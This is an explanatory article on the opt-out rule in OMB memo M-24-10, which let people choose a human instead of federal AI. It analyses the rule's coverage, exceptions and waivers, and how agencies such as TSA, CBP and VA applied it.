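# The right to a human alternative in US federal AI policy: the opt-out rule in OMB memo M-24-10

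## What the opt-out rule required

The opt-out rule let people decline certain US federal government uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and have a human do the task instead. It was one clause in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a long memo better known as M-24-10. Shalanda Young issued the memo on 28 March 2024 as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that gives federal agencies binding management instructions. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply, and OMB rescinded the memo on 3 April 2025, so the rule was in force for about four months. The White House's example was the face scan at airport security. Travelers were to be able to refuse it without losing their place in line, as Dixon (2024) reported in *Initial Analysis of the new U.S. governance for Federal Agency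 use*.

### Where the rule came from

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding list of five principles for automated systems. One principle was that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a person, where appropriate. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed OMB to write rules for the government's own use of AI. OMB published a draft two days later. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023), a civil liberties nonprofit, welcomed the draft for turning elements of the Blueprint, including opt-outs, into required practices. Conner (2023), writing for the Center for American Progress, a think tank, also traced the draft's principles to the Blueprint.

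Like any OMB memo, M-24-10 bound only agencies, not private companies. It covered nearly the whole executive branch, including independent regulatory agencies that the executive order had left out, and it applied to AI that contractors ran on an agency's behalf. OMB confirmed in its reply to public comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), that the memo did not bind state governments that run programs on federal money. This excluded many benefits that people think of as federal, such as unemployment insurance and food stamps, because states run them. One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make an agency switch off a noncompliant system. OMB cited the AI in Government Act of 2020, the Advancing American AI Act, and its older authority over federal information technology.

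OMB received 208 comments on the draft, and the clause changed a good deal before March.

| | Draft, November 2023 | Final memo, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where people reasonably expect a human, or where having none would do harm | An opt-out "must exist" | An opt-out is "especially critical" |
| Form of the opt-out | Prominent and convenient | Also readily available and accessible, without discriminatory burdens |
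| Fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigation | No exception in the clause | No opt-out needed if the AI serves solely these ends |
| Grounds for waiving the clause | The general grounds | The general grounds, plus a less fair human service or undue hardship |
| Part the AI's output plays in the decision | "a basis" | "a principal basis" |
| Deadline | 1 August 2024 | 1 December 2024 |

The change to the clause in the first row of the table is more than the clarification OMB described. Young's draft of *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* set a general duty to offer an opt-out "where practicable". A second sentence, without that qualifier, required an opt-out in the cases that mattered most. The natural reading is that an agency owed people a human in those cases even when providing one was awkward. In the final memo, the second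 sentence only emphasizes the first, so the unqualified requirement is gone.

### Which AI the rule covered

The clause applied only to "rights-impacting AI", and a system could qualify by meeting a definition or by appearing on a list.

Under the definition, the AI's output had to serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a specific person or entity. The decision then had to have "a legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on at least one of the following:

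- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy, which took in matters such as voting, free speech and unlawful surveillance;
- equal opportunities, for example in schooling, housing, credit or work;
- access to critical government resources or services, or the ability to apply for them, with healthcare, social services and transportation among the examples.

OMB did not define "principal." The wording "a principal basis" allows for more than one, so an agency could not avoid the rule merely by having a caseworker form a view as well. But the rule probably did not cover a risk score that the caseworker read alongside a dozen other documents. In *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, welcomed the opt-out but objected to this limit and asked OMB to cover systems that play a smaller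 part in decisions.

On the other side, Stanford RegLab (2023), in a letter from scholars and former officials, had warned OMB that the draft would cover harmless tools deep inside benefits systems, such as software that reads scanned forms, finds evidence in a file or sorts the queue. Their extreme example was the Postal Service, which could not let each sender opt out of digit recognition, a technology that dates from 1965. The objection is a good one, because nobody can describe a human alternative that wouldn't require rebuilding the mail system. The narrower definition partly answers it, since reading a ZIP code decides nothing significant about the sender. But the word "principal" in that definition can also exempt a score that nudges an official toward refusing a claim.

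Appendix I of the memo listed fourteen groups of purposes that OMB presumed to be rights-impacting, including predicting crime, assessing the risk posed by immigrants, detecting emotions, screening tenants, hiring and firing, scoring credit, deciding eligibility for critical government services, and identifying individuals by face in publicly accessible spaces. The list was not exhaustive. An agency had to presume that a system was rights-impacting if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. This standard was looser than the "principal basis" test in the memo's definition of rights-impacting AI, so a system could be covered by the list without meeting the definition.

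### The clause, phrase by phrase

Section 5(c)(v)(F) of M-24-10 required agencies to give people a way "to conveniently opt-out from the AI functionality in favor of a human alternative". This opt-out clause was one of the memo's "minimum practices", safeguards that an agency had to apply to covered AI or else stop using it.

The word "conveniently" applies to the act of opting out. OMB set no measurable standard for it, such as a maximum number of clicks or a maximum wait, and the clause set no deadline for the human to then do the work. An agency with a one-click opt-out that led to a six-week queue could have argued that it complied, though the argument would have been strained.

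The opt-out covered *the AI functionality*, which is narrower than the service, because M-24-10 applied only to the part of a system that relies on AI. Someone who declined an automated face match was entitled to have a person check their identity, but not to complete the whole application on paper.

Agencies had to offer an opt-out only "where practicable and consistent with applicable law and governmentwide guidance", and each agency made the first judgment about what was practicable. On a literal reading, an agency that found an opt-out impracticable did not need a waiver, because the duty did not apply, so it also avoided the reporting that waivers required. Agencies still had to document how they implemented the practices and be ready to show OMB. The neighboring clause on appeals was stricter, because an agency that found appeals impracticable had to create some other form of human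 oversight, and the opt-out clause required no such substitute.

An opt-out also had to be *prominent, readily available, and accessible*. The memo takes its definition of "accessible" from a 2021 executive order, under which people with disabilities must be able to use the service fully and independently. A separate minimum practice covered people who might not know that a service used AI. It required agencies to give reasonable and timely notice to users of the service whom the AI was likely to affect. Wherever feasible, agencies had to give this notice before the AI acted. They also had to consult affected communities about their opt-out procedures.

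M-24-10 described an opt-out as especially critical where people had "a reasonable expectation of an alternative", or where the lack of one would meaningfully limit the availability of a service or cause unwarranted harm. People would reasonably expect an alternative, for example, at an office that had served the public over a counter for decades. The memo also said agencies should "seek to ensure" that opting out did not itself put discriminatory burdens on people's access to a service, which is weaker language than the "must" elsewhere in the clause.

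A person opts out before the AI does its work, whereas the appeal practice in section 5(c)(v)(E) brings in a human after the AI has had a negative impact on someone.

### The ways out

Young exempted the Intelligence Community from all the minimum practices, including the opt-out rule, but encouraged it to follow them. The memo also did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, had asked OMB in *Comments Submitted to the Office of Management and Budget* to drop these wholesale exemptions. OMB answered that Executive Order 14110 had excluded national security systems from the memo, and that the Advancing American AI Act does not apply to the intelligence agencies.

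Other systems were not covered because they did not meet the definition of rights-impacting AI. Each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who could decide that a system on the Appendix I list did not meet the definition, based on a documented risk assessment of that system in its particular setting. The officer could not delegate the decision and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also had to check systems that were not on the list against the definition, but it did not have to make this report when a system did not meet it.

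The clause had its own exception for AI "solely used for the prevention, detection, and investigation of fraud" or of cybersecurity incidents, and for criminal investigations. Without it, people committing fraud could opt out of fraud detection. In footnote 52, OMB noted that other government guidance might require an opt-out from biometric identity checks, where software confirms who someone is from a face or a fingerprint, and that the exception did not affect those requirements. The exception removed only the opt-out requirement. Fraud detection was on the Appendix I list, so an agency that flagged someone's transaction as fraudulent still had to tell them.

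Waivers were the exception that worried outside groups most. A Chief AI Officer could waive any minimum practice for a specific system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The final memo added two more grounds for waiving the opt-out. The officer could show that a human alternative would make the service less fair, for example through a disparate impact on protected groups, or that an opt-out would impose "undue hardship on the agency". Hardship was easier to show, and cost alone might have been enough.

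The sentence that creates these two grounds cites section 5(c)(ii) as the authority for waivers, but that section covers extensions. OMB presumably meant section 5(c)(iii), which covers waivers. If so, waivers on these extra grounds required the same paperwork as any other waiver.

Only OMB, not the agency's own officer, could grant an extension, which delayed compliance by up to one year for a particular AI use that could not feasibly meet the deadline. The agency had to apply before 15 October 2024 with a detailed justification, an explanation of how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew an extension, so the last possible date for compliance was 1 December 2025.

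In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), EPIC praised the draft memo's requirement of convenient opt-outs but predicted that agencies would avoid strong safeguards by reading the definitions narrowly or granting waivers liberally. Its example was software that notifies applicants about missing documents, which makes no decisions itself but can cause someone to lose a benefit if a notice is late or mistaken. EPIC wanted independent oversight of agencies' decisions about which systems the definitions covered. It also wanted a few basic practices for all federal AI, so that protections would depend less on how agencies classified a system.

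CDT concentrated on waivers, asking for a strong presumption against them and for bulk waivers covering groups of similar systems only in extraordinary circumstances. It cited as a model the case law on agencies that skip public rulemaking for "good cause", where courts have refused to accept an agency's own efficiency goals as an excuse. CDT, EPIC, the American Civil Liberties Union and six other groups went further in a joint list of requests, *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum*, which included time limits, annual reviews and a core of practices that no officer could waive.

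OMB tightened the waiver rules, but by less than they had asked. The draft already required a written determination and a report to OMB within 30 days, but it let a waiver last as long as the agency used the AI. The final memo required the Chief AI Officer to make the decision personally, keep a central record, and reassess the waiver if conditions changed significantly. Each agency had to certify every year that its waivers were still valid and, so far as law and policy allowed, publish a summary of each one with its justification. OMB did not adopt the presumption, the time limits or the unwaivable core, and it kept bulk waivers for closely related systems with substantially identical risks. The officer who granted waivers was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

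The groups won public disclosure of waivers but little that would stop one, and the opt-out became easier to waive than it had been in the draft. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center seems to have been right when he told Federal News Network that the memo was among the most robust frameworks of its kind but had "major loopholes".

### Whether anyone could enforce it

The rule gave individuals no claim they could bring in court. Young stated in footnote 5 of M-24-10 that the memo "does not create rights or obligations for the public". The "right" to a human alternative was a duty that agencies owed to OMB. The minimum practices supplemented existing law without replacing any of it, so people kept any claims they already had under the Constitution's due process guarantee or the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts review agency decisions.

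Enforcement was therefore up to the government itself. Under the memo, an agency that did not comply had to stop using the AI. Some commenters asked OMB to back this up by making budget approvals depend on compliance. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit to that one in advance.

### An example: a benefits website that checks faces

Suppose a federal agency runs a website where people apply for a disability payment. To open an account, an applicant photographs her driver's license and takes a selfie. Software compares the two faces and blocks the account if the match is too weak.

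M-24-10 applies because the agency is civilian and the website is not part of a national security system, even if a contractor supplies the software. Appendix I lists the use of biometrics to control access to IT systems through which people reach benefits, so the agency must presume that the face check is rights-impacting. The definition supports the same conclusion, because the match score is a principal basis for refusing the account, and the refusal concerns one specific person and affects her ability to apply for a critical service. The Chief AI Officer might try to rebut the presumption if, say, trained staff re-examined every weak match before anyone lost access, but without such a step the attempt would fail.

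The agency must therefore offer applicants a human alternative if one is practicable. The agency has field offices and a call center, so an alternative is probably practicable. For example, a clerk could inspect the license in person or over video. To be prominent, the option should appear on the page that asks for the selfie, not just in the privacy policy. A blind applicant should also be able to find and use it with a screen reader. The alternative is "especially critical" here because an applicant with no working camera would otherwise be shut out.

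The agency's lawyers might answer that the face check exists to prevent fraud, but the word "solely" makes that argument difficult. Honest applicants also have to pass the check to get in, so it is a means of access as much as a fraud control. OMB gave no worked example that settles the point, so a lawyer could still argue it. Even if the argument succeeded, under footnote 52 the agency would still be subject to any other guidance on biometric identity checks.

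A waiver is the more promising route. If tests showed that clerks wrongly turned away applicants of one ethnic group more often than the software did, the officer could waive the opt-out on grounds of fairness. If video checks required hiring several hundred clerks, the officer could cite undue hardship. Either way, the agency would report the decision to OMB within 30 days and ordinarily publish a summary. An agency that only needed time to train its clerks could instead have asked OMB for an extension before 15 October 2024. Without a waiver or an extension, it had to offer the alternative by 1 December or stop using the face check.

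If the applicant takes the selfie and the software wrongly refuses her, it is too late for opting out to prevent the error. The agency must then tell her about the adverse decision and how to contact the agency. If she contests the decision, a person must reconsider her case where practicable.

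## Declining the face scan at airport security

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that screens air passengers, checks identities with a device called CAT-2. The device reads a traveler's identity document and compares its photo with a live picture of the traveler's face. The officer who stands beside the device is the human alternative.

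### The check and the refusal

A CAT-2 check has four steps:

1. The traveler puts a driver's license or passport into the reader, or hands it to the officer.
2. The device tests whether the document is genuine and looks up the traveler's flight and screening status, so most people don't need to show a boarding pass.
3. A camera photographs the traveler, and software compares the picture with the photo on the document. This is a one-to-one comparison, because the software looks at no one else's photo.
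4. The officer sees the result and decides. If the software finds no match, the officer compares the face with the document by eye and may ask for more identification.

The next passenger's scan overwrites the previous passenger's photo, according to TSA spokesperson Alexa Lopez in Government Executive's *How TSA’s opt-outs for biometric screenings informed White House AI policy* (2024).

To opt out, a traveler tells the officer before the camera takes the picture. The first two steps go ahead as usual, and the officer then compares the traveler's face with the document by eye, as officers did before the device had a camera. This closely matches M-24-10, which let people decline the AI functionality rather than the whole service. If a traveler declines the scan, the software does not analyze her face, but the device still reads her document.

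TSA also runs Touchless ID lanes for members of PreCheck, its program for vetted travelers. Travelers in these lanes don't show a document. Instead, the software performs one-to-many identification, searching a gallery of many people's photos for the traveler's face. Travelers have to opt in to Touchless ID. Notice matters much more at a CAT-2 podium, where travelers get the face scan unless they decline it.

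### Why TSA became the example

When OMB issued M-24-10, the White House promised that travelers "will continue to have the ability to opt out" of TSA's face scans without delay. Lopez said in the Government Executive article that TSA had already offered the opt-out "since day one" of deploying CAT-2. The policy, "if anything, codifies that", Lopez said, while other agencies would have to start offering one.

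TSA had also helped shape the rule. Lopez said the agency gave OMB examples of how it handled opt-out requests. Matt Gilkeson, TSA's chief technology, data and AI officer, represented the agency on a DHS group that passed the department's views on AI to OMB. The White House then used TSA as an example of the new requirement, which TSA said it already met.

The airport was also an unusually easy place to offer a human alternative. TSA already had an officer at every podium, trained to compare faces with documents, because someone had to step in when the software failed. A traveler who opted out took up only a few seconds of that officer's time. An agency that had replaced its counter staff with a website would have had to hire or reassign people, and the TSA example offered little guidance on how to do that.

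### Whether the rule covered one-to-one comparison

The White House treated the CAT-2 scan as covered, but M-24-10 does not clearly cover it. The list in Appendix I included identifying individuals by face in publicly accessible spaces. That describes Touchless ID fairly well, if a checkpoint counts as publicly accessible. CAT-2 only checks that a traveler matches the document she presents, and a lawyer could argue that verifying an identity this way does not count as identifying someone.

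If the list did not apply, the scan counted as rights-impacting AI only if it met the memo's definition. The definition named transportation among the critical services, and a person who cannot get through the checkpoint cannot fly, so that half is easy to satisfy. It is harder to show that the software's output was "a principal basis" for the decision, as the definition also required. Lopez said that TSA does not use the technology to replace human decisions, which, taken at face value, suggests that the output was not a principal basis.

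Her statement is more convincing when the software finds no match, because the officer then looks again and a refusal rests largely on the officer's judgment. When the software finds a match, the officer has little reason to look hard, so on a strict reading the match is probably a principal basis for letting the traveler through, which is the outcome that harms travelers least.

The definition also doesn't fit the usual objection to face scans well. People who refuse them mostly object to a government camera recording their face, whatever the officer then decides. M-24-10 protected privacy only against decisions or actions based on an AI output, and taking the photograph is separate from acting on the match. TSA could plausibly have argued that the scan fell outside the rule. It had no reason to, since it already offered the opt-out and doing so would have embarrassed the White House.

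The clause makes an exception for AI used solely against fraud and other crime. That exception would have helped TSA less, because Lopez defended biometrics partly as an efficient way to handle growing numbers of travelers.

### Whether TSA could have had a waiver

If the scan was covered and TSA had wanted to stop offering the opt-out, DHS's Chief AI Officer could have waived the clause on the grounds that the human check was less fair than the software or that offering it caused undue hardship. TSA would have had difficulty claiming hardship, because it said it had offered the opt-out from the start.

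Fairness looks like a more promising ground for a waiver. A DHS review published in January 2025 found the face matching highly accurate, according to Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025). High overall accuracy would not have been enough, because the waiver required comparing the software with the officers group by group, and even very accurate software can make most of its few errors on one group. The article also noted that researchers had found facial recognition tools misidentify Black people at much higher rates than others. Officers may well have a similar or worse bias, but TSA would have had to measure it.

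Even with good numbers, TSA would have had trouble justifying a waiver, because CAT-2 itself relies on an officer's visual check whenever the software finds no match. If officers were too biased to check the few people who opted out, they were also too biased to check the people the software had failed to match, some of them wrongly. A waiver would have ended the officer's check for travelers who asked for it while keeping it for those the software failed to match.

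TSA would have struggled to justify a waiver on the remaining, general ground, that opt-outs were an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. If the camera is faster than an officer, TSA might have said that opt-outs slowed the line. But in November 2024 twelve senators from both parties wrote to the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, that TSA had given Congress no evidence that face recognition was necessary to shorten waits, catch fraudulent documents or stop terrorists from boarding. Without such evidence, it would have been hard to show that a few refusals did serious harm.

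### Whether travelers could really refuse

TSA's policy is to tell travelers about the opt-out through signs. Lopez said in 2024 that the agency had "been pushing signage" at airports with CAT-2 and that monitors also described the scan as optional. A federal oversight body and an advocacy group have provided evidence that this did not work well.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, began studying face recognition at airports in 2019. Its staff published the results in May 2025. By then Beth Williams was the board's only member, because President Trump had removed its three Democrats in January. She could not form a quorum alone, so the staff issued the report without a board vote.

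In the 125-page report, the staff praised some of TSA's safeguards but warned of transparency failures and unclear consent practices, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of Congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. They advised TSA to keep the program voluntary and to expand the technology's scope or use only after determining that the benefits outweigh the added risks to privacy and civil liberties.

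PCLOB's staff found 97 complaints mentioning face recognition that travelers had filed with TSA between May 2023 and February 2024. That small number, for an agency that screens millions of people, is a poor measure of how often travelers had trouble declining the scan. TSA's complaint system had no category for face recognition, so travelers had to bring it up unprompted. Those who believed the scan was compulsory also had no reason to complain about not being offered a choice. All 97 complaints predate M-24-10, so they can't be used to judge whether the rule helped.

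The Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that campaigns against harms from AI, surveyed travelers about airport face scans. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) draws on hundreds of responses about trips through 91 US airports between March 2024 and 2 June 2025. Ninety-nine percent of respondents said no officer told them aloud that they could opt out, and nearly three in four said they received no notice of the face scan. Many felt the scan was mandatory, and some reported hostile treatment from officers when they tried to decline.

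These respondents were not a random sample. The League posted the survey on its website and shared it through social media, email and newsletters, as part of a campaign that also told people about their right to refuse. People who came away angry were more likely to respond than people who had a smooth trip. The League also wants TSA to halt the program, which is some reason for caution about its interpretation of the answers.

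Bias in who responded could explain one of the survey's two main figures more easily than the other. If half of all travelers noticed a sign, but those who did were a third as likely to fill in the survey, three quarters of respondents would report not noticing one. That is close to what Buolamwini and colleagues found, so a modest bias could have made the record look much worse than it was. But if officers told half of all travelers aloud that they could opt out, those travelers would have to be about a hundred times less likely to respond for 99 percent of respondents to report not being told. A bias that large is hard to believe, so spoken notice was probably rare.

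TSA officers rarely told travelers aloud that they could decline the face scan. This did not violate TSA's stated policy, which relied on signs, but it makes it doubtful that TSA met M-24-10's standard for covered systems, which required the opt-out to be prominent and accessible. Travelers who are blind or do not know the languages on a sign cannot read it. For blind travelers, being told by an officer that they can skip the photo may be the only notice that works.

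The survey supports a weaker conclusion about hostile treatment. It shows that some travelers had bad experiences when they refused the scan, but not how common this was. Its hundreds of responses covered 91 airports, an average of fewer than eleven per airport, which is too few to identify the checkpoints that handled refusals badly.

The overall figures also cannot show the rule's effect, because the survey covered about fifteen months of travel and M-24-10's safeguards were in force for only four of them. Even a before-and-after comparison might have found no change, since TSA said the rule did not require it to do anything new.

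### The airport after the rule

TSA kept expanding the program as OMB's rule was introduced and later withdrawn. Sixteen airports had the technology when a group of senators objected to it in 2023, and more than 80 had it in 2024, shortly after OMB issued the memo. By May 2025, TSA had more than 2,100 devices at over 250 airports and planned to expand to more than 430 airports.

In 2025 TSA and CLEAR, a company that sells faster passage through airports, also began testing e-gates at a few airports, where a camera and a barrier take over the identity check for CLEAR's paying members. Members choose to use the gates, so for now they resemble Touchless ID more than CAT-2. But opting out at a podium requires little extra staffing only because an officer is already there. If TSA made gates the standard way through, it would have to keep staffed lanes open for people who declined, and the hardship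 argument that looks weak today would become much stronger.

DHS OIG (2025) told Senator Jeff Merkley in a letter that it had announced an audit of the program on 21 January, during the four months when the rule was in force. *US Inspector General to audit TSA’s use of facial recognition technology* (Bielby, 2025) reported that the audit aimed to determine how far the technology improved screening while protecting passengers' privacy.

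The DHS inspector general published a summary in September 2026, numbered OIG-26-27, and classified the detailed findings. The summary describes a "significant weakness" in the technology's ability to protect the privacy of passenger data, according to Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The public cannot tell whether the weakness concerns the photos that TSA says it overwrites, the data from travelers' documents or something else. Refusing the scan protects travelers if the weakness concerns the photos, but does little if it concerns the document data, because the device reads the documents either way.

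Travelers could still decline the face scan in late 2026. Cope and Ladun wrote in October of the millions who "don't opt out". On 29 November, almost twenty months after OMB rescinded the memo, Engadget reported that the scan was still optional.

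## How other agencies applied the rule

TSA could offer a human alternative cheaply because an officer already stood at every podium. Other agencies had to work out who, if anyone, could take over from their AI. They described their intentions in the compliance plans that M-24-10 required them to publish, and reported their progress in their AI use case inventories, which most agencies must publish each year.

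A compliance plan is poor evidence that an opt-out existed. Worthington (2024), then Chief AI Officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), described the agency's plans in *Department of Veterans Affairs Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*. A council under the deputy secretary would oversee compliance, existing IT reviews would identify AI projects that staff had not reported, and VA would test language on responsible AI in a few contracts. VA could have done all of this without giving veterans a way to decline AI.

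### How many uses the rule reached

By 16 December 2024, two weeks after the deadline, agencies had reported 227 AI uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both, and OMB had granted 206 extensions. Both figures come from a web page by the federal Chief Information Officers (CIO) Council, *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024). The figure of 227 is too broad for studying opt-outs because the opt-out clause applied only to rights-impacting AI.

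The counts of 206 extensions and 227 covered uses can't be combined to show that 91 percent of covered uses had extra time. If they could, only 21 covered uses in the whole government would have lacked an extension. But Hysen (2024), who was Chief AI Officer at DHS, reported in *AI at DHS* that the department alone had 39 covered uses and only five extensions, which leaves 34 without one.

The 206 probably included uses that were not yet in the inventory. In mid-December, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) covered 37 agencies, but not the Justice Department. By 23 January 2025, OMB's updated *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) covered 41 agencies and listed 2,133 uses, of which 351 were rights- or safety-impacting. That was 124 more rights- or safety-impacting uses than in December, the same number that Justice reported. OMB gave no new total for extensions,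 so the share of covered uses that had one cannot be calculated from these counts.

VA (145 uses) and Justice together accounted for about three quarters of the January total. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 271 AI uses but classed only four as rights- or safety-impacting, and the State Department classed none of its 51 that way. Hospitals and law enforcement use AI in ways that affect people more, but gaps this wide suggest that agencies also read the definitions differently.

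The CIO Council listed unfinished independent evaluations, impact assessments and work on emerging risks as the most common reasons agencies sought extensions. Opt-outs were not on that list. But OMB extended the deadline for an AI use as a whole, so an agency that needed time to test its software probably gained time on the opt-out too. OMB rescinded the memo before any full-year extension ended. In deciding on extensions, OMB also considered whether a refusal would interrupt critical services, so agencies were least likely to be forced to shut down the AI they depended on most.

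### What agencies reported about opt-outs

In the last question of its *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), OMB asked agencies whether people had an established way to opt out of the AI and have a human do the task instead. Agencies had to answer only for uses they had classed as rights- or safety-impacting. The question was multiple choice, but the guidance does not list the choices. Because the question began with "where practicable", a plain "no" could mean either that an opt-out was impracticable or that the agency had not set one up.

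The closest available government-wide figure is in *AI in Action*, by Clare Martorana, the federal chief information officer. Martorana (2025) wrote that "nearly half of rights-impacting use cases" had a process to appeal the AI's outcome "and/or" opt out. OMB's form had asked about appeals and opt-outs separately. The combined figure doesn't show how many use cases offered an opt-out, since a use case could be counted with an appeal process alone.

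The figure means that more than half of rights-impacting uses had neither an opt-out nor an appeal process two weeks after the deadline. Even if all 227 uses were rights-impacting, no more than 113 had an opt-out, and the true number could be much lower. By contrast, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70 percent. Extensions and the clause's exceptions may explain much of the gap, but Martorana did not break it down.

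### How DHS complied without waivers

Hysen reported that 24 of DHS's 29 deployed uses already complied, five had extensions and none needed a waiver. Outside groups had worried about waivers, but the waiver power mattered less than expected because an agency had other ways to avoid offering an opt-out.

One example is the Hurricane Score, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to estimate the risk that a noncitizen released from detention will stop complying with electronic monitoring. Hysen classed it as rights-impacting even though officers are supposed to treat it as one factor among many. After his team had ICE test the score for bias, he concluded that it met every requirement of M-24-10.

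Hysen mentions no opt-out when describing the review, and ICE seems unlikely to have let people under monitoring decide whether software would score them. The exception for criminal investigations fits poorly because immigration supervision is mostly civil. The most likely explanation is that DHS considered an opt-out impracticable or inconsistent with the law. Neither conclusion required a waiver, so DHS did not have to publish its reasons.

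Hysen also found that 27 uses on OMB's presumed list fell outside the definitions. DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025) gives the number as 24. One of these uses was software in border surveillance towers that identifies whether a moving object is a person. Because agents review every alert, Hysen reasoned that the software was not a principal basis for any decision about someone's rights. He still told the border agency to apply the safeguards by February 2025. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, criticized this kind of reasoning, arguing that people tend to defer to automated outputs, which can then be used in an investigation or prosecution.

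An agency could also say that a system was not AI. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether to detain people after an immigration arrest, so it affects them more directly than the Hurricane Score does. DHS did not consider it AI, so the opt-out clause never applied. OMB's definition excluded software that only follows rules written by humans, no matter how serious the consequences of its output.

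### Face matching at the border

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, uses face matching on people entering and leaving the country. In March 2025 it renewed a program for departing travelers in which the airline or other carrier takes the photo. CBP uses the passenger list to build a gallery of passport, visa and earlier border photos, and its software compares the new photo with that gallery, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

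A traveler who objects tells the carrier, whose staff must then check the travel documents by hand. According to the Federal Register notice, CBP requires carriers to post "clear and visible signs" about this choice but lets them decide whether to announce it aloud. A traveler who can read the sign should therefore know to ask. The requirement is firmer than a promise in a plan because it specifies what carriers must do when someone refuses. It does not show how many signs were posted or whether gate staff accepted refusals without argument.

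The human alternative was practicable at CBP for much the same reason as at TSA. CBP's matching software has a minimum accuracy rate of 97 percent, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CBP expands facial recognition for non-citizens at borders* (2025). At that minimum, up to three in a hundred travelers could need a manual check even if nobody opted out, so CBP must have someone available to do it.

That reasoning fails for people in cars, because a driver has no chance to tell anyone they want to opt out before the camera takes the picture. In October 2024 EPIC objected to a CBP plan to photograph the occupants of an estimated two million vehicles a year as they drove across the land border at up to 20 miles per hour. A real opt-out would need a separate lane, or at least a sign far enough back for drivers to choose another lane.

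At DHS, the right to opt out depended more on citizenship than on practicability. A DHS directive from September 2023, six months before M-24-10, gave US citizens a right to opt out of face recognition in certain uses outside law enforcement. Hysen wrote that the department's requirements "largely exceed" those of M-24-10, but its opt-out right was narrower, because OMB's clause did not distinguish between citizens and noncitizens. The March 2025 notice was broader than the directive because it let any "individual traveler" decline the carrier's photo, although other rules could still require biometrics from a noncitizen.

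In October 2025, after OMB had rescinded M-24-10, DHS issued a final rule that lets CBP require biometrics from all noncitizens leaving the country. US citizens can still refuse and go through a manual inspection. Nextgov/FCW reported that DHS considers the system required by statute. If DHS is right, M-24-10 would probably not have prevented the change, because it required an opt-out only where consistent with applicable law.

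The photo also matters more for noncitizens. DHS often keeps their images for up to 14 days but deletes citizens' images within 12 hours, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*.

DHS did not rely on a waiver for traveler face matching, which was not among the five uses with extensions. The department could point to an opt-out that it had offered citizens before OMB required one. Its best defense for not offering noncitizens an opt-out was the law.

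### A suicide-risk model at Veterans Affairs

VA's REACH VET program is less visible to the people it affects than a camera at the border. It "uses AI to identify Veterans enrolled in VA care" who are at the highest risk of suicide, Worthington (2024) told a House committee that February. VA launched the model in 2017, and it identifies the top 0.1 percent by risk so that staff can direct prevention efforts to them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026).

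Veterans do not interact with this software directly. It flags one in every thousand, and the rest have no particular reason to learn that it assessed them. A flagged veteran who gets a call from a clinician may not realize that a model prompted it. Without the notice that M-24-10 separately required, neither group would know there was an AI assessment to decline.

The obvious human alternative is a clinician's own judgment of the veteran's risk. VA could easily arrange this for one person by leaving that person out of the ranking and relying on ordinary appointments. But clinicians see only the patients who come in, so their judgment would not replace the model's search of a whole population for people whose risk nobody has noticed. VA could not hire enough staff to do that search by hand.

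OMB's list presumed AI that assesses suicide risk to be rights-impacting, so VA needed an opt-out, an extension or some reason why the clause did not apply to REACH VET. The government-wide total of extensions does not show which VA chose. A waiver would have been easier to defend here than at the airport, because increased risk to safety was one of the general grounds for one. If the model finds people whom clinicians miss, letting them opt out could lead to deaths.

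A veteran might still have good reasons to refuse. In 2025 VA added military sexual trauma to the model's risk factors, and some people would not want software to draw conclusions from that part of their record. Competent adults can refuse most medical care, including care that would help them. The argument for a waiver is strong, but VA would have had to explain in writing why this case was different. If VA had instead found that an opt-out was impracticable, it would not have had to publish its explanation.

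VA's AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the clinician's notes, is a much easier case because the human alternative is for the clinician to write the notes. A VA spokesman said in Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026) that clinicians ask veterans for permission at the start of the visit, and that veterans can decline or have the tool turned off at any time. Being asked lets veterans know they have a choice. The spokesman was describing VA's practice more than a year after OMB rescinded the rule, so his account cannot show that the rule caused it. Veterans, advocates and former clinicians told Military Times that veterans' awareness of AI elsewhere in the department varied.

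### Proving identity on Login.gov

Login.gov is a shared sign-in service for government benefits and services online. Its face-matching software compares a user's selfie with the photo on an identity document. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Login.gov, classed the face matching as rights-impacting, the only one of the agency's AI uses with that label. GSA's *AI use case inventory* (2025) describes the benefit to users as "a fast, convenient way to prove their identity remotely".

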